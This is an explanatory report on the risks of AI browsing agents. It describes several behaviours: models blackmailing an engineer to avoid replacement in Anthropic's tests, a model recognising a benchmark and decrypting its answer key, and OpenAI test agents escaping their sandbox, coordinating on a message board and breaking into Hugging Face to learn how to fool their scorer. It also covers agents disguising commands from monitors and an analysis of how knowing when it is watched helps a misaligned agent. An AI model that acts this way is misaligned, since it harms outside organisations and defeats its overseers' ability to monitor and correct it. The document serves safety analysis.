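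Restricting where an agent can send requests limits disclosure without depending on the model's judgment. If the assistant could reach only a few travel sites, it couldn't contact the stranger's website, but it also couldn't read a small guesthouse's page. It could still send private text to the permitted sites, as in the folder demonstration. A stored index of the web, which Codex uses by default, avoids live requests to the sites, but its prices and opening hours may be out of date.

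OpenAI has a less restrictive measure called Safe Url. According to Blockchain News, when Safe Url detects that an agent is about to send conversation data to a third party, it either shows the user the data and asks for confirmation or blocks the request. This leaves more of the web available, but it interrupts the user and relies on her to notice what is private.

Developers can also screen pages before the agent reads them, at the risk of rejecting harmless ones. When Chen and colleagues used Astra as a detector, it wrongly flagged about 14 to 15% of harmless pages. At that rate, an assistant researching Lisbon would lose about four of every 30 harmless pages. The researchers also trained a small detector that wrongly flagged 1.35 to 7.40%, depending on the page format. It cost about $0.18 per 1,000 pages, compared with at least $18.95 for the leading models. But they trained and tested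 it on pages from the same collection, so it may do worse on other pages.

The developer can prevent accidental changes by keeping the assistant logged out of the traveller's accounts and stopping it from opening links in her mail, but then it can't check bookings that require a login. These measures, and limiting which sites it can contact, would do little to protect her from false bank details in an email. She would have to phone the hotel to check them, which uses up some of the time the assistant saved her.

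## What a misaligned model could do with information

A browsing agent can do harm by accident or because an attacker uses prompt injection. A misaligned model might also use what it reads to pursue its own aims. Information helps with almost any goal, so the model could benefit from reading widely even if its aims were ordinary.

### Why almost any goal makes information useful

Decision theorists can put a number on how useful a piece of information is. They score each outcome by how much the decision-maker wants it, which they call its utility. The average of these scores, weighted by probability, is the expected utility. Then:

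*value of information* = *expected utility with the information* − *expected utility without it*

Suppose an agent can choose a safe option with a reward of 6, or a risky one with an equal chance of a reward of 10 or 0. The risky option's average reward is 5, so an agent that knows nothing more will take the safe one and get 6. If it can first find out how the risky option will turn out, without giving up any reward to do so, it will get 10 half the time and 6 the other half. Its average reward rises from 6 to 8, so the information is worth 2.

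Less reliable information is worth less. If a tip is right 80% of the time, the risky option pays 8 on average after a favourable tip, and the tip is worth 1. If the tip is right 60% of the time, the risky option pays only 6 on average even after a favourable tip, so the tip is worth nothing.

The statistician I. J. Good proved in *On the Principle of Total Evidence* (1967) that an agent that maximizes expected utility never lowers its expected utility by getting more information before it acts, because it can ignore what it learns and do what it would have done anyway. The proof applies whether the agent wants to cure a disease or steal money. It assumes that getting the information uses no resources and has no other effects, which isn't always true. For example, a burglar who tries a door to see if it is locked may set off the alarm.

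*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) shows how to identify facts that are useless for a particular goal from a diagram of cause and effect. Adding an arrow from a fact to the agent's decision represents letting the agent see the fact, and the fact is valuable if this lets the agent achieve a higher expected utility. A fact can't be valuable if an agent that already knows its own decision and everything else it can see would learn nothing more about the payoff from it. Everitt and colleagues prove that no other test based on the diagram alone could rule out more facts. Their proof covers single decisions and facts that the decision can't change.

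In one of their examples, a university uses a model to predict applicants' grades. They assume that an applicant's race affects which high school they attend, that the school affects their grades, and that gender affects neither. Knowing an applicant's school therefore helps the model predict grades, while knowing their gender doesn't. The model's best predictions will also vary with race, even if race is left out of its data, because an applicant's school is partial evidence of their race. To prevent this, the university would have to withhold the school too. A developer who wants to keep a fact from an agent has the same problem, since the agent may be able to infer that fact from other information.

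An agent may also benefit from changing the thing it is learning about. Everitt and colleagues describe a system that recommends posts and earns a reward when users click on them. Its designers want it to learn users' opinions, but it might also get more clicks by showing polarising posts that make those opinions more predictable. An earlier paper, *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019), applied this kind of analysis to a question-answering system, which can influence people through its answers alone.

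Whether anyone is watching may be one of the most valuable facts a misaligned agent can learn. Suppose the agent gets 6 for obeying a rule. If it breaks the rule, it gets 10 when nobody is watching and 0 when somebody is. People watch half the time. These are the same payoffs as before, so knowing when people are watching is again worth 2.

| What the agent can find out | How often it breaks the rule | How often somebody sees it do so |
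|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Never | Never |
| A tip that is right 80% of the time | 50% of occasions | 10% of occasions |
| Exactly when people are watching | 50% of occasions | Never |

If the agent can't tell when people are watching, they can deter it from misbehaving by watching just over 40% of the time, but if it can always tell, they have to watch all the time. A tester who sees the agent only when somebody is watching would conclude that an agent that can always tell is perfectly obedient.

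Language models don't generally choose by calculating expected utility. The argument describes what a misaligned agent could gain from information, but only experiments can show whether real models use information this way.

### An agent that has to try everything

An agent can learn some things only by trying them, which may be dangerous. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, study reinforcement learners that are guaranteed to eventually do as well as possible from whatever position they are in by then. The guarantee holds in any computable world, meaning any world where a program could calculate the probability of each result of the agent's actions.

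Cohen and colleagues also assume that the real world contains "no heaven", meaning that nothing the agent can do will earn it almost the maximum reward forever. They prove that, with probability 1, any event will then either happen or become inaccessible. An event is inaccessible if the agent stops getting recognisable chances to cause it. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent will end up either destroyed or "incapacitated", meaning so restricted that it can't destroy itself. A weaker guarantee, that the agent's performance approaches the best possible on average over time, leads to nearly the same result.

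To see why, suppose the agent has pressed a red button 100 times without any benefit. It could still be in a world where the next press brings the maximum reward forever. The agent has to do well in that world too, so it can never stop pressing the button for good. For the same reason, it can never rule out anything else it might try, including things that could destroy it. If one of these has a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time, it has about a 37% chance of surviving 100 attempts and a 0.004% chance of surviving 1,000.

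The theorem covers any event, including disasters that harm people. Developers would want those events to become inaccessible, which is roughly what a sandbox is for.

An agent that maximises its expected reward may stop exploring. In an example from the paper, one action always gives a reward of 0.5. Another gives nothing until some unknown date, after which it gives 1, but there is a 50% chance that this date will never come. The agent values each step's reward 10% less than the previous step's. Trying the uncertain action once at the start raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to about 0.59, so exploring is worthwhile. If it tries that action at step 100 and gets nothing, the chance that the action will ever give a reward falls to about 1%. Another attempt would then lower the expected value to 0.46 or less, so the agent stops exploring because the information it could gain is worth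 less than the reward it would give up.

The theorem doesn't apply directly to language models, which aren't guaranteed to eventually do as well as possible in every computable world. The theorem concerns an agent that learns forever in a world that never restarts, but developers usually stop training a language model before they release it, and its tasks end. A language model's training data also describes many dangers, so the model doesn't need to discover them by experiment.

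The paper is more relevant to how developers train agents. Cohen and colleagues point out that much reinforcement learning research assumes an agent can recover from any mistake. That assumption fails on live websites, which was part of Habryka's objection to training agents there.

Mentee, a proposed safer agent, explores by letting a mentor choose its action. The more it expects to learn, the more likely it is to hand over the choice. In the long run it does at least as well as its mentor and almost never defers to it. In a simple simulation it outperformed both its mentor and agents that explored for themselves. Mentee's decreasing reliance on its mentor resembles the hope that a limited agent will need less supervision as it learns. But Mentee is only as safe as its mentor, because handing over the choice doesn't prevent a disaster that the mentor might cause while exploring.

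### Leverage from a company's email

Information about people can give a model power over them. In June 2025, Anthropic published a study of "agentic misalignment", in which models acting as company agents chose harmful actions to achieve their goals. The study tested 16 models, according to the programmer Simon Willison's blog post *Agentic Misalignment*. The best-known scenario came from Anthropic's earlier tests of Claude Opus 4. The model had access to emails implying that the company would soon replace it with another AI system, and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. Opus 4 often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead.

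VentureBeat reported that leading models from major companies used blackmail 65% to 96% of the time in scenarios with a conflict over goals. In other scenarios, models leaked defence blueprints or took actions that could have killed someone.

The model learned both its motive and its means of blackmail from the emails. If it hadn't been able to send messages, it could still have made the threat in its next reply if the engineer was the person using it. Blocking its access to the engineer's private messages would have been more effective than blocking its ability to send them. But Anthropic planted the incriminating emails, so these rates are evidence of what models do when they have leverage over someone, not of how often they would find it in a real mailbox.

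Critics can reasonably object that the scenario is artificial, since a real company is unlikely to give an agent a threat to its existence and a perfect opportunity for blackmail in the same few emails. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 calls the blackmail test "fairly contrived" and one of its more unrealistic tests. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) think the Claude 4 models treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and acted as they expected an AI in such a story to act. In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

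This makes the blackmail look less like a settled plan to survive. But real mailboxes sometimes contain emails about affairs and dismissals, and a model that mistakes them for fiction could still send a real threat.

Kutasov and colleagues also found that nearly all of Claude 4's alignment training consisted of chats without tools, and that the good behaviour it learned there didn't reliably carry over to its work as an agent. This is a reason to study limited agents, since testing the same model as a chatbot could easily have missed the problem.

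The researchers tried several ways to fix this in a version of Sonnet 4 that misbehaved 22% of the time, on average, in tests of blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting similar temptations reduced the rate only to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also discussed its values, the rate fell to about 3%. Examples of the assistant advising a user who faced an ethical dilemma worked as well as the largest set of examples about resisting temptation, with about 1/28 as much text, even though they didn't resemble the tests.

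Training a model on temptations that closely resemble those in a test can hide a problem without solving it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had this kind of training and almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training.

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the research, reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has never resorted to blackmail in the test, while Opus 4 did so up to 96% of the time. But Anthropic had declined to publish full results for Haiku 4.5 on a set of tests that included blackmail. In a passage that Willison (2025) quotes, Anthropic explained that the model had often remarked that it was being tested, so its behaviour might not match what it would do in a real situation.

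Anthropic tried to get around this problem with Opus 4.6 by weakening the internal signals associated with being in a test. Its researchers identified these signals by comparing the model's internal activity on prompts that described a test with its activity on prompts that described an ordinary conversation. With the signals weakened, the model mentioned tests much less often, and its rates of blackmail, sabotage and framing stayed near zero. This is better evidence than a perfect score alone. But the researchers still found fairly frequent signs in the model's internal activity that it recognised the blackmail test. Anthropic acknowledges that its audits can't yet rule out a Claude model choosing to take catastrophic action on its own.

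### Working out that it is a test

A model with a search engine can investigate its own situation as well as other people's. BrowseComp tests web research with 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find online. While answering them, Claude Opus 4.6 worked out that it was being tested, identified the test, and decrypted the answer key, according to the OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents.

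This was rare. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that an improved check for cheating had found 11 "unintended solutions", fewer than 1% of the questions, in a run where one copy of Opus 4.6 delegated the research to others. Some of the 11 were answers that had leaked onto the web, so the model may not have recognised the test in every case. When Anthropic blocked the leaks and asked those questions again, the model answered eight of the 11 correctly, and its overall score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%.

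| Model and set-up | Unintended solutions found by the improved check | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, one agent | 3 | 83.97% | 83.73% |
| Opus 4.6, several agents | 11 | 86.81% | 86.57% |
| Sonnet 4.6, one agent | 9 | 74.72% | 74.01% |
| Sonnet 4.6, several agents | 11 | 82.62% | 82.07% |

The effect on the scores is small, but the model discovered something about its situation that the testers had not told it. The discovery did not require permission to change anything on a website, though the model could run code as well as search. As far as these reports show, the model used its discovery only to get the right answer. A misaligned model could use the same discovery to behave well until the test was over, like the fully informed agent in the table of payoffs.

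Anthropic has some evidence that recognising tests affects how Opus 4.6 behaves. In a broader set of simulated conversations, weakening one of the signals associated with tests led to a moderate increase in misaligned behaviour. The model became more willing to help users do harm and to follow harmful instructions from whoever had set it up. The effects on deception and on seeking power or self-preservation were smaller. One explanation is that the model behaves better when it thinks it is in a test. Anthropic also considers that suspecting a test may be part of how the model recognises a harmful request, in which case it would do the same with real users.

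Developers can block web pages that contain test answers and check transcripts for cheating. Anthropic did both for Humanity's Last Exam, a test with 2,500 questions, and had people review the suspicious cases. An improved check later found three more instances of cheating. These measures protect the scores, but they can't stop a model from inferring that an oddly specific question comes from a test.

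### Sources that persuade the person checking

An agent that does research controls what evidence its user sees. Suppose it reads 20 studies of a drug, of which 14 find that the drug doesn't work and six find that it does. If it cites three of the six and quotes them accurately, a user who checks every citation will find nothing wrong. The user would have to know about the other studies to see that the answer is misleading.

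WebGPT's training gave it an incentive to choose sources this way. Nakano and colleagues warned that if it had been able to fill in forms, it could have edited Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking reference. The model could have learned to do this without a human demonstration. If it happened to try such an edit and got a higher score, reinforcement learning would make it more likely to do it again.

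WebGPT also tended to accept the assumptions in a question, which Nakano and colleagues saw as an early sign of selecting evidence to please. A person who asks why a treatment works may get sources that support that assumption. WebGPT may have been following the question's wording rather than trying to persuade, but the user still gets a one-sided answer. OpenAI added that citations can give an answer "an air of authority" and obscure basic errors. WebGPT made false statements less often than GPT-3, but people may have been more likely to believe its false statements.

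These observations of a 2021 model are weak evidence of how often today's research agents mislead people. Researchers could compare the pages an agent read with the ones it cited, or ask the same question with opposite slants and see whether the evidence changes. Either test would be better than counting accurate citations, since selective citations can all be accurate.

Nakano and colleagues suggested debate as a remedy, with models trained to find evidence for and against a claim. In the drug example, an opposing model would be trained to look for evidence such as the 14 studies that the first model left out. A human judge would still have to decide which studies were more reliable.

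### How information helps alignment

Citations can improve human oversight as well as weaken it. Few people can judge a technical claim from memory, but many can tell whether a quoted passage supports it. Nakano and colleagues found that this was a clearer task for the people rating WebGPT's answers. They expected the raters to agree more often, which makes ratings more useful for training. People could also inspect every search and click that led to an answer, a record that GPT-3 without a browser didn't provide.

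Access to the web also made the model more truthful. Every version of WebGPT gave a larger share of true answers on TruthfulQA than every version of GPT-3. In one example, which Nakano and colleagues chose to show a success, people asked what happens if you smash a mirror. GPT-3 answered that you will have seven years of bad luck, while WebGPT answered that you might cut yourself and that people might be angry with you.

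They think the improvement came partly from Bing's filtering and partly from instructions to prefer trustworthy sources. They also think WebGPT invented fewer facts than GPT-3, but they didn't test this directly because people found subtle inventions hard to spot. But WebGPT almost always tried to answer the TruthfulQA questions and sometimes relied on very poor sources, whereas GPT-3 answered "I have no comment" to 49% of them when given a prompt that encouraged caution.

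Information can also help an agent do what its user wants. Suppose an agent that aims only to please its user is booking her a hotel in Lisbon. A refundable room is worth 6 to her. A cheaper room with no refund is worth 10 if she goes and 0 if she cancels, and the agent thinks both are equally likely. Finding out whether her plans are firm is worth 2, because it raises the expected value of the best booking from 6 to 8, so the agent has a good reason to ask her before it books. An agent that could read her mailbox might find the answer without interrupting her, but it would also have access to all her other email.

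## Whether technical limits hold as capability grows

Developers can rely on limited agents only if the agents stay limited. A limit can fail because the software enforcing it has a flaw, because someone set it up wrongly, or because it was only an instruction that the model didn't follow. All three kinds of failure happened in 2026, mostly while companies were training or testing their agents.

### The attack on Hugging Face

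In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could hack. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent must use a known weakness in a piece of software to retrieve a hidden code. Each agent worked in a sandbox without internet access, and OpenAI meant it to work alone. The agents could install software packages through an internal service that could reach the internet.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents found previously unknown flaws in this service and used them to get online. They also used the service as a message board. They then found login credentials that people had accidentally made public, and used these credentials and further flaws to break into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for developers.

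Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's server processes, gained administrator control of a group of its machines, and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's finding that the agents reached only five datasets of customer content, all apparently related to the test. Hugging Face had to rebuild the affected machines and replace credentials, but found no tampering with the public models it hosts.

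Hugging Face's own monitoring caught the intrusion. When Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, it still didn't know whose agents were responsible. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July and linked it to the intrusion the next day. By then, agents had also taken administrator control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. In Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell counts both this takeover and the break-in at Hugging Face as a loss of control.

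OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the agents' transcripts. Two work for METR, which evaluates AI agents, and one for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 used the message board, and about 700 of those joined the attack on Hugging Face. If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents, 6% used the board and 3.5% joined the attack.

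Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' reasoning, concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scorer worked and how to fool it. The agents had worked out within hours how to produce the hidden codes, but they wrongly believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. Hugging Face, which could see only what the agents did, had inferred that they wanted to steal the test's solutions. The attack did not improve their scores.

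Some agents recognised in their reasoning that attacking another company was probably unauthorised, but continued. One stopped for this reason, then resumed when another agent posted "GO" on the message board. Others refused to take part. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" but was finding out what it could do, and was fairly cautious about it (Fortune, 2026). An agent can therefore do serious damage without trying to harm anyone.

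### Many agents against one barrier

A barrier that would stop almost any single agent may not stop all of them when there are thousands. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each agent independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting through. If 100 agents try, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 1%. If 20,000 try, it is about 86%.

If the agents worked alone, a second barrier with the same odds would reduce the chance that any of the 20,000 gets through to about 0.02%, because a single agent would have to pass both. But if agents can share what they learn, one of them only has to pass the first barrier and tell the rest, who can then all work on the second. The chance of getting through both rises to about 75%.

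OpenAI's agents shared what they learned. An agent that found working credentials posted them for the others, and some agents risked failing their own task by running experiments to gather information for the group. On 19 July, agents running a different model found key material that earlier agents had left in storage and used it to regain administrator access. Habryka had worried that agents would leave material for later runs, but he expected them to do it on the public internet rather than through their developer's own software.

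OpenAI concluded that it needs several independent barriers. Based on the invented numbers, the extra barriers will probably add much less protection than they seem to unless OpenAI also keeps agents from communicating.

### Earlier signs in ordinary tasks

The trouble began two months before the attack, during tasks unrelated to hacking. On 8 May, an agent in training had to fill in a spreadsheet from online documents, but it had no internet access. It tried to get online through the package service and failed. On 12 May, an agent that needed a protein database file left a note asking other agents to upload it. By 26 May, agents had managed to get online.

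In another training task, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but the page had no way to set one. The agent explored its surroundings, gave itself full control of the machine and changed the time. The reward it received made it more likely to do something similar again. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model behind the July attack. This is good evidence for Habryka's view that rewarding agents for results can strengthen unwanted behaviour.

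Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs. One of its teams saw the message board and some unauthorised internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled the security alerts in July did not understand their significance.

After the agents' activity caused the package service to fail on 4 July, OpenAI removed the credentials the agents were using and blocked the weak points it knew about. It restarted the hacking tests on 7 July. The agents were online again the next day and soon had a new message board.

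### Other agents that exceeded their limits

Anthropic's models also broke into real organisations during hacking tests. TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed* explains that in some of the year's incidents, configuration errors left a route to the internet open although the models had been told they were in a simulation. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, July 2026) reported that the tests dated back to April and involved three models. One model, Mythos 5, published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. If a model believed the testers, it may have thought its target was imaginary. That would make the incident much weaker evidence of misalignment than the attack on Hugging Face, where some agents knew they were attacking a real company.

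In September, an OpenAI agent in training got past a network filter and queried an outside chatbot (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, September 2026). The immediate harm seems to have been small, but the bypass came after OpenAI had spent much of the summer strengthening its limits on internet access.

On 15 October, India's cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, announced that AI agents being tested had reached the live systems of several Indian organisations and read business records, including personal and confidential data. Aryan's *AI agents accessed Indian systems, sensitive data without consent* reports that the agents used credentials exposed in places such as public code. None of the organisations noticed. According to Financial Express' *How rogue AI agents accessed Indian business records*, AI companies discovered the access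 in their own reviews and told CERT-In, which did not name the companies or models or say how many organisations were affected. The harm CERT-In described came from reading alone, so barring the agents from changing anything would not have prevented it.

NDTV's *AI Agents Accessed Indian Firms' Data Without Permission, Government Says* also mentions a breach involving the Australian government, but does not name the system or explain which limit failed. It says agents compromised some US government sites, while the Associated Press wrote in September only that they had probed such sites.

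In another October case, which did not start as a hacking test, the research company Trajectory Labs asked agents to get the official answers to maths problems that didn't exist, and repeatedly told them never to give up. The problems supposedly belonged to FrontierMath, a test run by the research organisation Epoch AI. AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* reports that on 20 October about 40 agents began looking for administrators' credentials and private records on Epoch's real website. Epoch noticed and set up a channel for the agents to write to its staff. In three hours, Epoch received 487 messages and recorded more than 200 attempts to reach its test records.

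Trajectory Labs moved the experiment to a copy of the website. Some agents recognised the copy, found the real site's address and went back to it. When the researchers blocked that route, the agents tried others. Some posed as Epoch's staff, though nobody had told them to do that or to hack anything. Trajectory Labs said the agents ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch could not confirm this independently.

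The cases differ in which limit failed and who found out.

| Case | What the agents had permission to do | What failed | Who found out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July | Solve hacking tasks offline and install packages | Software: unknown flaws in the package service | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
| Anthropic's tests, disclosed in July | Attack simulated targets | Configuration: an open route to the internet | Anthropic |
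| OpenAI's training run, September | Train behind a network filter | Software: the filter | OpenAI |
| Indian organisations, disclosed in October | Do research and testing tasks online | Instruction: the agents exceeded their assigned tasks, helped by exposed credentials | The AI companies |
| Epoch AI, October | Look for answers to maths problems | Instruction: the agents had orders never to stop | Epoch AI |

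OpenAI disclosed a milder case on 18 November. After its context (the text the model works from) was reset, an agent wrote scripts that would have secretly copied outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but it never ran them. OpenAI suspects that safety training to make the model resist prompt injection may have caused this, but is not sure.

### The British tests

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has measured how often agents act without authorisation. Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026*, reports that with safeguards switched off, agents did so on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs (about 8%), taking 19 unauthorised actions in total. With so few runs, the true rate for these tasks could plausibly be anywhere from about 4.5% to 14%.

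The 19 actions were also concentrated in 10 of the 122 runs. If they had been spread at random, they would probably have affected about 18. Perhaps an agent that has exceeded its limits once is more likely to do so again, or a few of the tasks were especially tempting. If the first explanation is right, stopping an agent after its first unauthorised action would prevent many of the later ones.

The institute tested GPT-6 Astra in a fully simulated network before the model's release. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, September 2026) reported that Astra attacked targets outside its assigned scope in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These were supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people will install. Nobody had asked for them, and OpenAI's filters against hacking were off.

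This is a large increase between two successive models, but it doesn't show that Astra is more willing to break rules, because the figures count only completed attacks. If both models had attempted an attack in 40% of runs, success rates of 73% for Astra and about 16% for Sol would have produced the same result. OpenAI found Astra better behaved than Sol in simulated office and coding work, so a difference in skill is a reasonable explanation. A model that is equally willing to attack and much better at it is still more dangerous to network owners.

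### What switching off safeguards changes

Testers switch off safeguards to find out what a model can do and tends to do without them. The results are good evidence about the model and any barrier left in place. OpenAI expected its sandbox to contain the agents without help from the safeguards in its products, so the July attack was a fair test of the sandbox, though not of ChatGPT or Codex as customers use them.

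OpenAI later ran ExploitGym with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software, which could reduce the agents' tendency to attack the test's infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. If the same reduction applied to the British test on the live internet, the share of runs with an unauthorised action would fall from about 8% to 0.08%. A company that ran a million such tasks would still have about 800 of these runs. Most customers' tasks give agents far less incentive to take unauthorised actions, so the number in ordinary use should be much lower.

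OpenAI also tested its other defences on records of the attack. The reviewing model it offers in Codex would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record it checked. OpenAI's current system for monitoring chains of thought would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. These results are encouraging, but OpenAI had already studied the attack and improved its monitoring for this kind of behaviour. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and after a real alert on 27 June, the staff on call advised that the test could continue.

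Agents may learn to deceive the monitors as well. Wijk and colleagues found that in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, agents had disguised some of their commands as other commands, though only on a small scale. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it saw changed the records that its graders and monitors read. The agents described their deception openly in their chains of thought, which would make it easy to catch as long as models keep reasoning in readable text.

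The missing safeguards explain much of what happened in July, but the harm was real, and OpenAI was actually running its agents without those safeguards. The main model in the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so safeguards that covered only released products would not have protected Hugging Face. A developer that wants to learn from limited agents also has to limit the agents in its own laboratory.

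### Capability, persistence and mistakes

Many people concluded from the attack that limits fail as agents become more capable. Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, thinks the best models will find any exploit that exists if nothing else restrains them. The British comparison of Sol and Astra supports the same conclusion. WebGPT was safe in 2021 partly because it was too weak to find a flaw in its browser, and developers can no longer rely on agents being that weak.

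But training and reasoning time changed along with capability. The main model in the attack was about the same size as GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a much smaller part. OpenAI had trained the main model to be unusually persistent and to collaborate with other agents. OpenAI also gave some agents far more time to reason than its customers can buy, and agents that reasoned for longer were more likely to use the message board.

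Impossible tasks made matters worse. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and some of these probably have no solution. These 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that a model had solved. Trajectory Labs' agents were also given an impossible task and told not to stop.

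This gives developers some easy ways to reduce the danger without making models less capable. They can limit how long agents work, remove broken tasks, and reward agents for reporting that they are stuck. OpenAI says it is now training models to make such reports. In July, a time limit might have prevented more harm than a new sandbox.

Some security specialists see the incidents mainly as familiar mistakes. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that the attack used existing methods but was new in its speed and autonomy. Several failures were ordinary and fixable. OpenAI had given many agents the same login for the package service, testers had left routes to the internet open, and Indian organisations had left credentials where anyone could find them. CERT-In recommends that developers block all network access by default and test agents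 with fake credentials.

Fixing the known mistakes would have prevented some of these cases, but it is not always enough. OpenAI's repairs to the package service in July kept the agents offline for about a day. The agents then used flaws that even the software's maker did not know about, so OpenAI could not have known to fix them. No developer can fix the security of every organisation that an agent might reach once it is online.

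Capability also determines which flaws matter. A badly designed package service is harmless if every agent that uses it is too weak to exploit it. As agents improve, they can escape through flaws that companies have safely ignored for years. Developers can use the same agents to look for those flaws first, as OpenAI now does, but an agent needs only one or two to escape, so developers have to find and fix nearly all of them.

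### Agents built for hacking

The worst incidents involved agents that developers had assigned to work on hacking, often with their safeguards turned off. The 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face are not typical of agents that book hotels. A booking agent has less reason to look for software flaws, and its user will usually accept that a hotel is full.

The difference is smaller than it seems, though. The agents that tried to escape in May were working on spreadsheets and protein files. Trajectory Labs' agents were looking for answers to maths problems, and OpenAI's long-running model got around its sandbox while doing ordinary research for staff. In each case, an agent met an obstacle and treated it as part of the problem to solve. A booking agent could do the same when a website rejects a payment card or asks for a login the agent doesn't have.

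Skill at hacking is also hard to separate from skill at programming. A model that can find and repair flaws in a customer's code can usually find them in its own sandbox. Developers can train it not to exploit them, and the large effect of ChatGPT's normal instructions suggests that models respond when told what the limits are. But an ordinary coding agent given weak instructions and an impossible job may show some of the same behaviour.

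### Counting incidents

METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. These incidents show that the Hugging Face attack was not isolated, but we can't calculate how often agents exceed their limits because nobody has published the number of comparable runs in which they didn't. The rate would be 0.44% if the 44 incidents came from 10,000 runs, but 0.000044% if they came from 100 million.

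A rise in reported incidents could mean that agents are behaving worse, that companies are running more of them, or that people are looking harder. All of these probably contributed in 2026. OpenAI searched its old training records for misbehaviour only after the July attack and found cases it had not known about.

The count also misses an unknown number of incidents. In India, none of the affected organisations noticed that an agent had read their records, and the public knows only because AI companies chose to tell CERT-In. A company that monitors poorly will find fewer incidents to report than one that searches carefully, so a low count may reflect poor monitoring.

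The British tests do have a known total number of runs, but the institute chose the tasks and switched off the safeguards. To estimate the risk from ordinary agents, researchers would need developers to report how many runs they monitored, what the agents had permission to do, which safeguards were on, and how many runs exceeded their limits. METR wants companies to track incidents systematically and to let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. Adding the number of uneventful runs to those records would take little extra work, and would let researchers tell whether each new generation of agents is staying within its limits more often than the last.

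## Whether human approval keeps agents within bounds

The most common limit on an agent is a person who approves its actions or watches it work. Unlike a sandbox, this limit depends on someone paying attention.

In 2023, the research group ARC Evals (now METR) tested what language-model agents could do on their own, with a person supervising every run. The experimenters sometimes let an agent take several routine steps before checking on it, but they approved every action it took while browsing the web. They had instructions to stop if the agent was about to do something illegal or deal with a person who hadn't consented. In a phishing task, an experimenter played the victim.

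ARC Evals recognised that an agent might get a harmful action past the experimenter by making it look innocent. Its tests strongly suggested that the agents of 2023 couldn't do this, but it warned that later agents might. Wijk and colleagues found that, by July 2026, some of OpenAI's agents were disguising their commands. Developers had also become more relaxed about browsing, and many products now let agents read web pages without asking.

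### What people do with approval prompts

Users tend to stop approving each action as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with agents from late 2025 and early 2026. New users of Claude Code let it work without any approval in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, so these users had chosen to turn the requests off.

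Most of the agent's turns were short, with a median of about 45 seconds. But the cutoff for the longest 0.1% of turns rose from under 25 minutes in October to over 45 in January, then fell somewhat. Among customers who had connected their own software to Anthropic's models, a person was involved in 87% of the agent's actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on complex ones. Both figures are probably too high, because the model used to estimate them sometimes reported human involvement where there was none.

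Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approved 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic's earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gave the figure as 93%.

A high acceptance rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because most of a coding agent's requests are harmless. If 10 of 1,000 requests are dangerous, a careful user might reject all 10, along with 20 harmless ones that she doesn't want, and approve the other 97%. A careless user who rejects 30 requests at random would have the same acceptance rate but would stop only 0.3 dangerous actions on average.

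The rate also leaves out every action users have told the agent not to ask about. By Anthropic's count, 62% of users had turned off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

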